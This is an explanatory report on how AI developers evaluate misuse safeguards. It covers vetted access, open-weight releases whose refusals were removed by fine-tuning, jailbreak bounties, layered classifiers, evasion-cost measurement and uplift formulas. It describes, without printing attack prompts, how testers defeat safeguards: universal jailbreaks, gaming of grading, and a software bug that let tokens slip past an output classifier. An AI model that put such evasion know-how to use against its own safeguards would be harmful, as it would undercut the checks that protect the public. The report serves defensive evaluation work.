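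A vetted account can also benefit more people than were vetted. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner program in which security companies use the models in their own products and in work for clients. Access stays with the partner, and depending on the work, the safeguards "can include" identity verification, logging and human oversight. Since any of these may be absent, an evaluator would need to know which ones each partner has in place before counting them, and would also need to judge what the partner's clients could obtain indirectly.

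Vetting replaces some checks on the request with checks on the person, so the evaluation has to test the vetting too. It should cover impostors, stolen accounts and dishonest employees of an approved company. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers consider extra monitoring where they have relaxed other safeguards, but it says that detailed monitoring may be inappropriate for users who handle classified information. Such users could have both looser refusals and lighter monitoring, so preventing misuse would depend mostly on the identity check.

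When a more capable model goes on public sale, it is easy to overlook the difference between what the model can do and what its customers can get it to do. In November, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reported that OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 on general sale two weeks after limiting a model with comparable cyber capabilities to vetted security teams. The article advised banks to assume that attackers have the same tools as defenders. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's assessment that both GPT-6.2 models have reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. But ordinary customers get the models with standard safeguards, while Red customers can turn some of the refusals off. PYMNTS's advice therefore holds only for attackers who can defeat the standard safeguards.

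### When anyone can remove the safeguards

If a model's weights will be openly released, the evaluator should assume that none of the developer's safeguards will hold. After the release, the developer can no longer run classifiers or ban accounts, and users can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it.

OpenAI applied this assumption before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as an attacker could. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing, and then others to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's best internal methods. They did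 not release these versions.

The first step easily reduced refusals to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. The released model had scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the additional training, it beat the expert baseline of about 20%. But it remained worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

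The researchers then compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High level of capability. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

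Cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. The trained model still scored below o3. On simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level security puzzles. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working in private but would probably deter one trying to stay hidden on a live system. Account monitoring would not limit the tries, since the attacker would run the model on their own machines.

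OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what was already available. On most biology tests, another existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. In the SecureBio tests, the modified version scored 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

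The researchers did not give the other open models the same additional training as gpt-oss. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that the release added little. However, the training sets were small, the tools were basic, and some scores had a margin of error of several points, so a patient attacker might get more out of the model than the researchers did. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one release seeming to matter.

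Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one safeguard that could in principle survive the release of a model's weights, because it can keep the model from learning the material. OpenAI cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets by about half. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such cut, so this attempt seems to have had little effect. An evaluator should count data filtering as a safeguard only if the model remains weak in the filtered subject after someone has tried to retrain it.

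Stolen weights call for the same assumption about safeguards, but the risk depends on how well the developer prevents theft and on which version a thief would find. Bowen and colleagues point out that companies that keep several versions for research may hold one that never had safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that outsiders can also reproduce some of a model's abilities, without its safeguards, by training a second model on its outputs.

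### Expected, weakest plausible, or none

The right level of safeguards to assume depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. The expected level is how the safeguards work on an ordinary day, with the coverage recorded in the logs. It suits estimating common, low-effort misuse, where many people try the default route and few persist, and measuring how often the safeguards interrupt honest customers.

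For a rare but catastrophic harm, one determined person may be enough, and that person will look for a route with weak safeguards. The evaluator should therefore assume the weakest plausible level of safeguards. That means choosing the least protected route the attacker has a realistic chance of using, leaving out safeguards that have only been promised, and allowing for the failure of any safeguard that nobody has checked recently. Which route this is depends on the attacker, since a novice working alone is unlikely to get access to Daybreak Red, while an employee of an approved company may already have it. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to state their assumptions about an attacker's skills, tools and resources, which lets others dispute the choice of route.

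"Plausible" needs limits, or a cautious evaluator could assume that every safeguard fails at once and simply repeat the test without safeguards. A reasonable rule is to include a failure if it has happened at this developer or a similar one, if testers have caused it, or if the developer has no evidence against it. Under this rule, an evaluator who is told that a safeguard has "most" coverage would treat the coverage as incomplete until someone identified the rest.

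Assuming no safeguards is right when deciding whether to publish a model's weights, or how well to protect weights that stay private. For a hosted service, an estimate based on that assumption is usually too pessimistic to use alone.

When the choice of safeguards is disputed, evaluators can report results at more than one level of safeguards. If the model is acceptable even at the weakest plausible level, the dispute doesn't affect the decision. If it is acceptable only at the expected level, the decision depends on the records of coverage and exemptions, so those records deserve the closest audit. In the two-route example, a developer willing to accept a 3% success rate would release the model if it used the average of 2.2%, but hold it back if it used the attacker's 4%. The developer could then make the exempt route harder to enter, or close it, and test again.

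## How is the strength of safeguards measured?

The simplest measure of how well safeguards hold is the share of harmful requests that the system blocks. That share means little unless readers also know how hard the testers tried, because someone whose request fails can change it and try again. A better measure for a determined attacker is the evasion cost, the time or money a person must spend to get a given amount of harmful help despite the safeguards.

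The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set out a five-step procedure in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025). It asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they meet those requirements, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards are sufficient. In May 2025, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, several of whom work at the Institute, applied the procedure to a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their paper gives much more detail about whom to hire as testers, what to pay them and how to score the results.

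### Requirements and requests

Developers can base a safeguard requirement on a usage policy. In the Institute's example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. This makes the developer responsible for the outcome and gives testers a claim to try to disprove.

The requirement should also specify the type of attacker. Clymer and colleagues chose someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on a harmful project. A test designed around that person is poor evidence that the safeguards would stop a state intelligence service. This lack of coverage for skilled attackers may be common, since the Frontier Model Forum found that its members' cyber policies mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled ones.

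The developer then describes the safeguards. The Institute sorts them into system safeguards, which stop people who have access from getting harmful help; access safeguards, which keep people out; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others working. The hypothetical developer uses all three kinds, including refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans and daily repairs. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

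Next, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests. The set should cover every stage of the project, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. If some requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute milder ones, but has to show that its safeguards treat the substitutes as strictly as the originals. The people who build the safeguards shouldn't see the set, or they might tune the system to block those particular requests.

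The choice of requests can affect how strong safeguards appear. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), testers sought answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model that Anthropic had protected with classifiers. Four of the testers' reports substantially answered the hardest question, while more than 30 substantially answered the easiest. The safeguards would have looked much weaker if all ten questions had been like the easiest one.

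### Hiring people to break the safeguards

Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that uses two groups of testers. It hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, and it runs a bug bounty, a public program that pays anyone who finds a weakness. The contractors get a wage plus a bonus that grows with the harmful help they obtain, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. Bounty participants earn money only when they succeed.

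Testers should not own shares in the company or gain from the launch. An employee with shares could lose money by finding a jailbreak that delays a release, and might unconsciously stop looking a little early.

The testers also get every resource the attacker would have. They can use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget, and they know at least as much about the safeguards as the public will. They may send the model any request and start with whichever look easiest, whereas a real attacker has to work through a project roughly in order. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give testers more than they expect attackers to have, such as higher request limits.

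These choices are conservative, in that they tend to make evasion look easier than it would be for the attacker. They work only if the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the deployment. SecureBio, which tests models before release, asks for versions as close as possible to the one the public will get, with the safeguards on. The developer should also avoid training its safeguards on the testers' attempts, except through the same repairs it will make after launch. Otherwise the safeguards become fitted to one group's methods and look stronger than they would be against other people.

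An evaluation can be too conservative. If the testers are far better than any novice, they may show only that a professional could get past the safeguards, and the developer might hold back a model whose safeguards would have stopped the novices it was worried about. Clymer and colleagues warn that such an evaluation risks "crying wolf".

### Grading the answers

A jailbreak often produces a worse answer than the model would normally give, so counting every answer as a full success overstates the danger. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another.

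Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 is no help and 1 is as much help as the model would give without safeguards. In practice, another language model often does the grading by comparing the answer with a list of facts that a model without safeguards usually provides. The scale is relative to what the model can do, so an answer graded 1 may still be harmless if the model is weak.

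Testers paid for points will look for ways to game the grading. In Sharma and colleagues' study, many of the best-scoring answers were very long and gained points through sheer volume. The researchers suspect that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested, and they concluded that the testers found it easier to game the grading than to get past the classifiers.

Evaluators must also decide how much to tell the testers about the right answers. A real novice can't easily tell a correct protocol from a plausible wrong one, and may lose weeks following the wrong one. The most realistic test hides the answers and penalizes every wrong submission. A more cautious test hides them but lets testers resubmit without penalty, perhaps once every five minutes. The most cautious test reveals the answers in advance, so testers know at once when the model is wrong. Clymer and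 colleagues chose the middle option. Testers who return month after month will eventually learn the answers anyway, so a long-running evaluation tends towards the most cautious option.

### From grades to a curve

For each tester, the evaluators plot the total help obtained against the hours spent trying to get past the safeguards. The shape of this evasion-cost curve matters as much as its end point. Suppose two testers each get full answers to ten requests in 50 hours. One needs about five hours per request. The other gets nothing for 45 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak (a method that works on the vast majority of questions in a field) and finishes all ten requests in the last five hours.

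Both testers average five hours a request. But if the second tester's method became public, everyone else could skip the first 45 hours. The other tester has much less to pass on. This is why safeguard evaluations focus so much on universal jailbreaks, and why Clymer and colleagues want testers to search the web and black markets for methods other people have found.

The evaluators then combine the curves and extend them beyond the hours they tested. The extension is probably the least certain step, especially when few testers obtained anything. Developers can use the combined curve to estimate risk, but they must also assume how many people would attempt the project and how long they would persist.

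### Bans and repairs as extra time

Account bans would spoil the test if they were left on. Testers would spend some of their paid hours opening new accounts instead of searching for ways past the safeguards. The results would also vary widely depending on who happened to get banned.

Clymer and colleagues measure the time needed to replace a banned account separately from the main test. In the main test, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their total, but lets them continue. A different group of testers measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust that figure for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

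Suppose the second group finds that replacing a banned account takes five hours. One tester's results in the main test might then look like this:

| Total help obtained (sum of grades) | Hours searching | Bans so far | Hours including bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 30 |
| 5 | 40 | 4 | 60 |

Bans account for a third of the final 60 hours. If criminals sold usable accounts so cheaply that replacing one took half an hour, the total would fall to 42 hours with the same classifiers. A developer that relies on bans therefore needs to test its identity checks as seriously as its classifiers.

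Leaving out the developer's repairs distorts a test in a different way, by making the safeguards look weaker than they are. A novice can use only a few answers a day, because the rest of the day goes into the project. By the next morning, the developer may have noticed the jailbreak and patched it. A tester who finds the same jailbreak could get through all the requests in an afternoon, before any patch. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice benefits from at most three answers a day, so the developer in their paper patches its system after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes sooner.

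If jailbreaks are rare, the main test gives the developer few chances to see how well patching works. The developer can then run a separate test in which it makes several variations of one jailbreak, gives each to a different tester, and starts patching. The hours testers need to find a working jailbreak again after a patch count toward the effort needed to evade the safeguards. Patching only helps against projects that take a long time. If a few answers are enough to cause severe harm, even a patch made within a day comes too late, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

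*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, says that current evaluations concentrate on safeguards around the model and don't address all of the access controls and monitoring. It also says that developers have no agreed way to judge whether their safeguards are effective.

### Testing one layer or the whole system

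Developers also test safeguards such as classifiers one at a time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this identifies faults earlier and more precisely, while testing the whole system can reveal faults that no component has alone. Sharma and colleagues found such a fault when an apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a software error, which let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) reach the tester after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The classifier would have passed a test on its own because it had flagged the answer.

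It is tempting to test each component and multiply the results. Suppose an input classifier and an output classifier each miss 10% of harmful exchanges. If their failures are independent, the pair misses

10% × 10% = 1%.

To calculate how often an input classifier and an output classifier both miss a harmful exchange, evaluators need the output classifier's miss rate on the exchanges that the input classifier has already missed. Suppose the input classifier misses 10% of harmful exchanges. If the output classifier misses all of those too, the pair misses 10%, and the output classifier contributes nothing. If it misses half of them, the pair misses 5%.

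Sharma and colleagues sent a sample of their testers' prompts to versions of the model with progressively more protection. A helpful-only model gave substantial harmful answers to only about 16% of the prompts, probably because the testers had altered the questions so much. Refusal training reduced this to 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

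The output classifier therefore missed a quarter of the harmful exchanges that reached it. Suppose a separate test had found that it missed only 5% of harmful answers in general. Multiplying 2% by 5% would have predicted a final rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the actual rate. Going by these figures, refusal training also seems to have done little against these prompts, although the people who wrote them were trying hard to get past it.

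Developers can choose safeguards that are less likely to fail together. Cunningham and colleagues compared how several classifiers scored the same jailbreak attempts. A probe of the guarded model agreed less with a separate language-model classifier than two such classifiers agreed with each other. Pairing the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attempts than pairing the two classifiers, even though all of them were trained on similar data.

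Lower agreement between the layers does not mean they are independent. The comparison used old jailbreak attempts, but a new attacker will look for requests that defeat every layer at once. Only testers who attack the complete system can show how hard those requests are to find.

### What a clean result can rule out

If each of an attacker's attempts has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that the safeguards hold through 500 attempts is

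0.995^500 ≈ 0.08, or about 8%.

An attacker who made 25 attempts a day would need less than three weeks to reach 500.

Testers often have to draw conclusions from failures that never happened. Suppose they make 1,000 independent attempts and the safeguards stop every one. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

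(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.3%.

If safeguards never fail in a test, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of attempts. For a thousand attempts, that limit is 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, so the test can't rule out safeguards that most such attackers would beat. To show with the same confidence that an attacker making 500 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 29,000 attempts without a failure.

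Real attempts aren't independent, which can make the estimate misleading. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so the 500th attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first. A thousand slight variations on one bad idea also provide little more evidence than a single attempt, so a large number of attempts is much weaker evidence if they all came from a few people or one automated list. Repeating the calculation with the number of testers instead of the number of attempts gives a more cautious estimate.

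### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues' study is one of the largest published tests of this kind, and its best-known numbers come from two different systems. Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model uses the list to generate training examples for the classifiers.

For the human test, Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. At full detail, no report answered more than five.

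That system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have offered it to customers. The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

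The thousands of hours of human testing were therefore spent on a system that was too strict to use. The practical version was tested only against prepared attacks, which didn't adapt to its defences. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer after about 14 attempts. One answer is far from a complete project, and no single method in the automated test worked on all ten questions. Even so, the study doesn't show how long a skilled person would need to defeat the practical version.

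The result for the strict system is also weaker when measured by the number of testers. None of the 183 testers found a universal jailbreak, but as many as 1.6% of similar people might still succeed with similar effort. If a thousand of them tried, that would be 16 people, and one would be enough to publish a method. The testers also averaged only about 26 hours each.

Cunningham and colleagues continued the work with four safeguard designs, which Anthropic tested using human testers. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it alone got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

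| Design | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| A probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier, with a joint decision | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

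The last design uses less than a twentieth as much computing power as the original one, partly because the probe reuses calculations that the model has already made. It refused about one ordinary request in 2,000 during a month-long trial on live traffic.

The gain in strength is less certain. At the original design's rate, 198,000 queries would have uncovered three or four high-risk vulnerabilities. If the last design were no better than the original, the same number of queries would still uncover one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The designs also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through the series. The trend is encouraging, but the counts are too small to rank the four designs.

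The test of the last design took about 1,736 hours, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. These figures support very different estimates of how long it takes to evade the safeguards. An attacker who starts from nothing and has average luck might need about 1,736 hours, although an estimate from a single success is very rough. But among many attackers, the luckiest or most skilled may need only 30 hours, and the others can then copy the method. For a harm that one person could cause, the shorter time deserves more weight.

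A footnote in the paper shows that results depend on who does the testing. The bounty participants found no method of getting the third design in the table to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed automated tools and substantial effort. Anyone who saw only the bounty results would have overestimated how well the system resists experts.

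### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that this time had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. The Institute still found some weakness in every system it had tested.

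In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that month, Xander Davies of the Institute reported that the time specialists needed to evade some models' safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months (Davies, 2025). He also reported that, within one model, they needed about five hours to get help with a narrow category of biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. A single evasion time for the whole model would hide that difference.

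Davies attributes the improvement to developers' effort and investment. General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, so developers can't assume that a more capable model will be better protected and have to test each new one.

The Institute's tests in spring 2026 also covered cyber misuse. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that specialists took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to earlier safeguards, and the final version may have been stronger.

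Hours of expert work are also hard to translate into a beginner's time. A beginner might need weeks to do what a specialist does in six hours, or might never manage it. But the beginner needs almost no time if a specialist publishes or sells the method.

Measuring the cost in money accounts for the possibility that an attacker will pay for help. In July 2026, the non-profit testing organization FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. That is a strong result against a casual user, but it doesn't rule out a jailbreak by the novice that Clymer and colleagues describe, who may have up to $30,000.

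## How are capability and safeguard results combined into an estimate of risk?

Capability tests and safeguard tests give results in different units. A capability test might show that an AI model makes a novice five times as likely to succeed at a harmful project, while a safeguard test might show that getting each harmful answer past the safeguards takes eight hours. To decide whether to release the model, a developer needs to know how much harm to expect if both results are right.

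Clymer and colleagues combine capability and safeguard results in an "uplift model", a formula for the harm per year that a deployed AI model adds. They treat safeguards as a delay, because someone planning harm has limited time and getting past the safeguards leaves less of it for the project.

### The formula

The uplift model has seven inputs. An "attempt" here means more than two weeks of work by a novice.

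| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Damage from each successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| T | Time a person puts into an attempt, with distribution f(t) | Experts on the threat |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the AI model | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unprotected AI model | Experts, using capability evaluations |
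| Q | Requests a person makes per week to the unprotected AI model | Experts, using capability evaluations |
| E(r) | Time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards | Safeguard evaluation |

The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral is the average chance of success, with the chance after each length of time weighted by the share of people who work for that long. Multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of successes, and multiplying that by D gives the expected damage.

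A developer calculates R once for a world without the AI model, using p_none, and once for the model with its safeguards, using a third curve, p_post. Uplift is the difference:

uplift = R_post − R_none.

The paper's equation for R_none contains p_pre, apparently by mistake. The paper defines p_none for this case but never uses it, and the accompanying text describes a world in which nobody has deployed the AI model. As written, the equation would subtract the risk of the unprotected model, so any safeguard that caused a delay would produce a negative uplift. The calculations below use p_none instead.

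The developer derives p_post from the other curves. A person who makes Q requests a week to the unprotected model needs r/Q weeks to make r requests. With safeguards, the same requests take r/Q + E(r) weeks. Clymer and colleagues assume that the person has then made the same progress, so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

For example, someone who makes 10 requests a week makes 40 in four weeks. If getting each request past the safeguards takes another fifth of a week (eight working hours), the 40 requests take eight weeks longer. The person's chance of success after 12 weeks with safeguards is then the same as after four weeks without them, so the safeguards triple the time needed.

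### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 100 people a year attempt the same harmful project, and each success counts as one unit of damage, so D = 1. Sixty people stop after 4 weeks, 30 after 20 weeks and 10 after a year. The average is

0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 52 = 13.6 weeks.

Without AI, each week of work adds 0.02 percentage points to a person's chance of success. With the unprotected AI model, each week adds 0.1 points. The expected successes per year are then

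- without AI: 100 × 0.02% × 13.6 = 0.27
- with the unprotected model: 100 × 0.1% × 13.6 = 1.36
- with safeguards that triple the time needed: 100 × 0.1% × 13.6 ÷ 3 = 0.45.

The unprotected model adds 1.09 successes a year. The safeguards reduce that to 0.18, removing about five-sixths of the added risk, even though everyone can still possibly evade them.

Uplift needs a floor of zero, because a person who found the AI model slower than working without it would stop using it. Without that floor, if the safeguards multiplied the time by six, the formula would predict 0.23 successes, fewer than with no AI at all. In this example, estimated uplift reaches zero when the safeguards slow people down fivefold, because the model without safeguards makes each week of work five times as productive. Some uplift may remain even then, since a person could use the model only for the few requests where its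 help is worth the wait.

Clymer and colleagues point out that measures outside the AI system also fit into the formula. They lower the damage from a success or the chance of achieving one. If DNA companies screened their orders well enough to halve everyone's chance of success, with or without AI, the uplift of 0.18 would fall to 0.09.

### Unequal delays

The example assumes that the safeguards slow everyone equally. In practice some people find a way past them much sooner than others, which is why E(r) is a random variable in the uplift model. Suppose the safeguards don't delay half of the attackers at all and slow the other half fivefold. The average slowdown is still threefold, but the expected number of successes is

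0.5 × 1.36 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.82.

Uplift is then 0.54, three times as high as when everyone faces the same delay.

It also matters when the delay comes. Suppose everyone needs eight weeks to find a universal jailbreak, which then works on every request at no further cost. A person who makes 40 requests loses eight weeks, exactly as before. But someone who works for a year still loses only eight weeks and has 44 left, while a person who works for 20 weeks has 12 left. The 60 people who stop after four weeks do better without the AI model. The expected number of successes is

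60 × 0.08% + 30 × 1.2% + 10 × 4.4% = 0.85.

| Effect of the safeguards | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1.36 | 1.09 |
| Eight weeks to find a universal jailbreak, then no delay | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| No delay for half of the attackers, fivefold slowdown for the rest | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Threefold slowdown for everyone | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| At least a fivefold slowdown for everyone | 0.27 | 0 |

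A developer that put only an average evasion time into the formula could therefore underestimate the uplift by a factor of three.

### What the assumptions leave out

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the formula. They admit that some are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Some assumptions are easier to make conservative than others.

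The most doubtful assumption is that the AI model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. This leaves out some effects that would make the safeguards look better. For example, the formula counts a ban only as a delay, but a ban followed by a report to the police might end the attempt. Other omissions make the risk look smaller than it is. An attacker might buy a jailbreak and spend almost no time on the safeguards. AI help might also make a successful attack more destructive. If it doubled the damage, the uplift under the threefold slowdown would be 0.63 instead of 0.18.

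The formula also holds the number of attempts constant, but a capable assistant might lead people to try who otherwise wouldn't. With 150 attempts a year instead of 100, the uplift under the same safeguards would be 0.41.

The uplift model treats attempts as independent, but attackers can share what they find. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each year that someone publishes a universal jailbreak in January and the developer can't repair the fault. Expected successes rise to

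0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 1.36 = 0.54,

and uplift rises from 0.18 to 0.27. The successes would also cluster. In an ordinary year of the example, the chance of three or more successes is about 1%, but in a year with a public jailbreak it is about 16%. An average over all years hides how bad the worst ones could be, so Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure of the safeguards.

The uplift model also assumes that people send a protected AI model the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unprotected one, and that they gain nothing from exceeding a fixed number of requests per day. Real attackers could skip a blocked request and look for the answer elsewhere, which would shorten the delay. The assumed daily limit suits a novice in a laboratory better than a cyberattack in which an AI agent does much of the work.

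The remaining assumption is that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. It excludes quick attacks, for which the uplift model is least suitable.

### When a few answers are enough

Suppose that a single answer contains all the useful help the AI model can give. Getting that answer past the safeguards still takes eight hours, but the attacker has to do it only once. The average attacker loses a fifth of a week out of 13.6 weeks, and the expected number of successes is 1.34. Uplift is 1.07, almost as high as with no safeguards, even though each request is as hard to get through as in the example where uplift was 0.18.

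Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their argument is also hard to make when there are many ways to cause the harm, because test requests are then unlikely to represent them all. They suggest testing a harmful task that is especially easy or looks especially innocent. If people can't get help with that task, they probably can't get help with the others. The developer would still need evidence that success on one task predicts success on the rest.

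The formula doesn't apply to harm that an AI model causes on its own initiative, because no attacker is deciding how much time to spend.

### Success curves from human trials

Experts can guess the success curves, but a randomized trial with human participants can measure parts of them if the researchers record what share of each group has succeeded by each day. The group without AI provides an estimate of p_none, and the group with an unprotected AI model provides one of p_pre.

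*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest such trial in a physical laboratory up to that time. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that represent steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that the combined results were not dangerous. All participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

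Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled all five, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

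The trial was also too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

AI may have helped people get further without helping them finish. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But participants who used AI more did no better at that task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the hardest task, and a novice may not have noticed these errors.

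The trial's length also limits its use as a source of success curves, since its 39 four-hour sessions add up to about four weeks of full-time work. In the worked example, people who continue for 20 weeks or more account for over 80% of the expected successes, so most of the risk would come from a part of the curve that the trial did not cover. The researchers also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

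### Which safeguards the participants faced

Hong and colleagues state that the AI models had no safety classifiers switched on. They don't describe the models as helpful-only or mention removing refusal training, so the models may still have refused some requests. Refusals were probably rare, because the tasks were ordinary laboratory work with harmless materials.

The trial is therefore closer to a pre-mitigation test than to a test of a deployed product. It roughly estimates the difference between p_none and p_pre but gives no information about E(r). A developer can't cite the small effect as evidence that its safeguards work, because the most important ones were off.

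The size of the effect still helps show how strong safeguards need to be. If AI made each week of work in the example 1.42 times as productive instead of five times, uplift without safeguards would be 0.11, and safeguards that added 42% to the time would remove it. At the upper end of the interval, 2.62, uplift would be 0.44, and safeguards would have to add 162% to the time to remove it. These figures are only illustrative, because success on one laboratory task is not success in a whole project. They also apply only to models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

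Other tests have found larger effects. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, describes a study in which people without expertise wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet. The ratio of success rates would be smaller. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate. Writing a feasible plan is also only part of the work. CSIS argues that the same help is worth more to someone who already has a laboratory, so p_pre for novices could badly underestimate the risk from a trained insider.

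### Better trials

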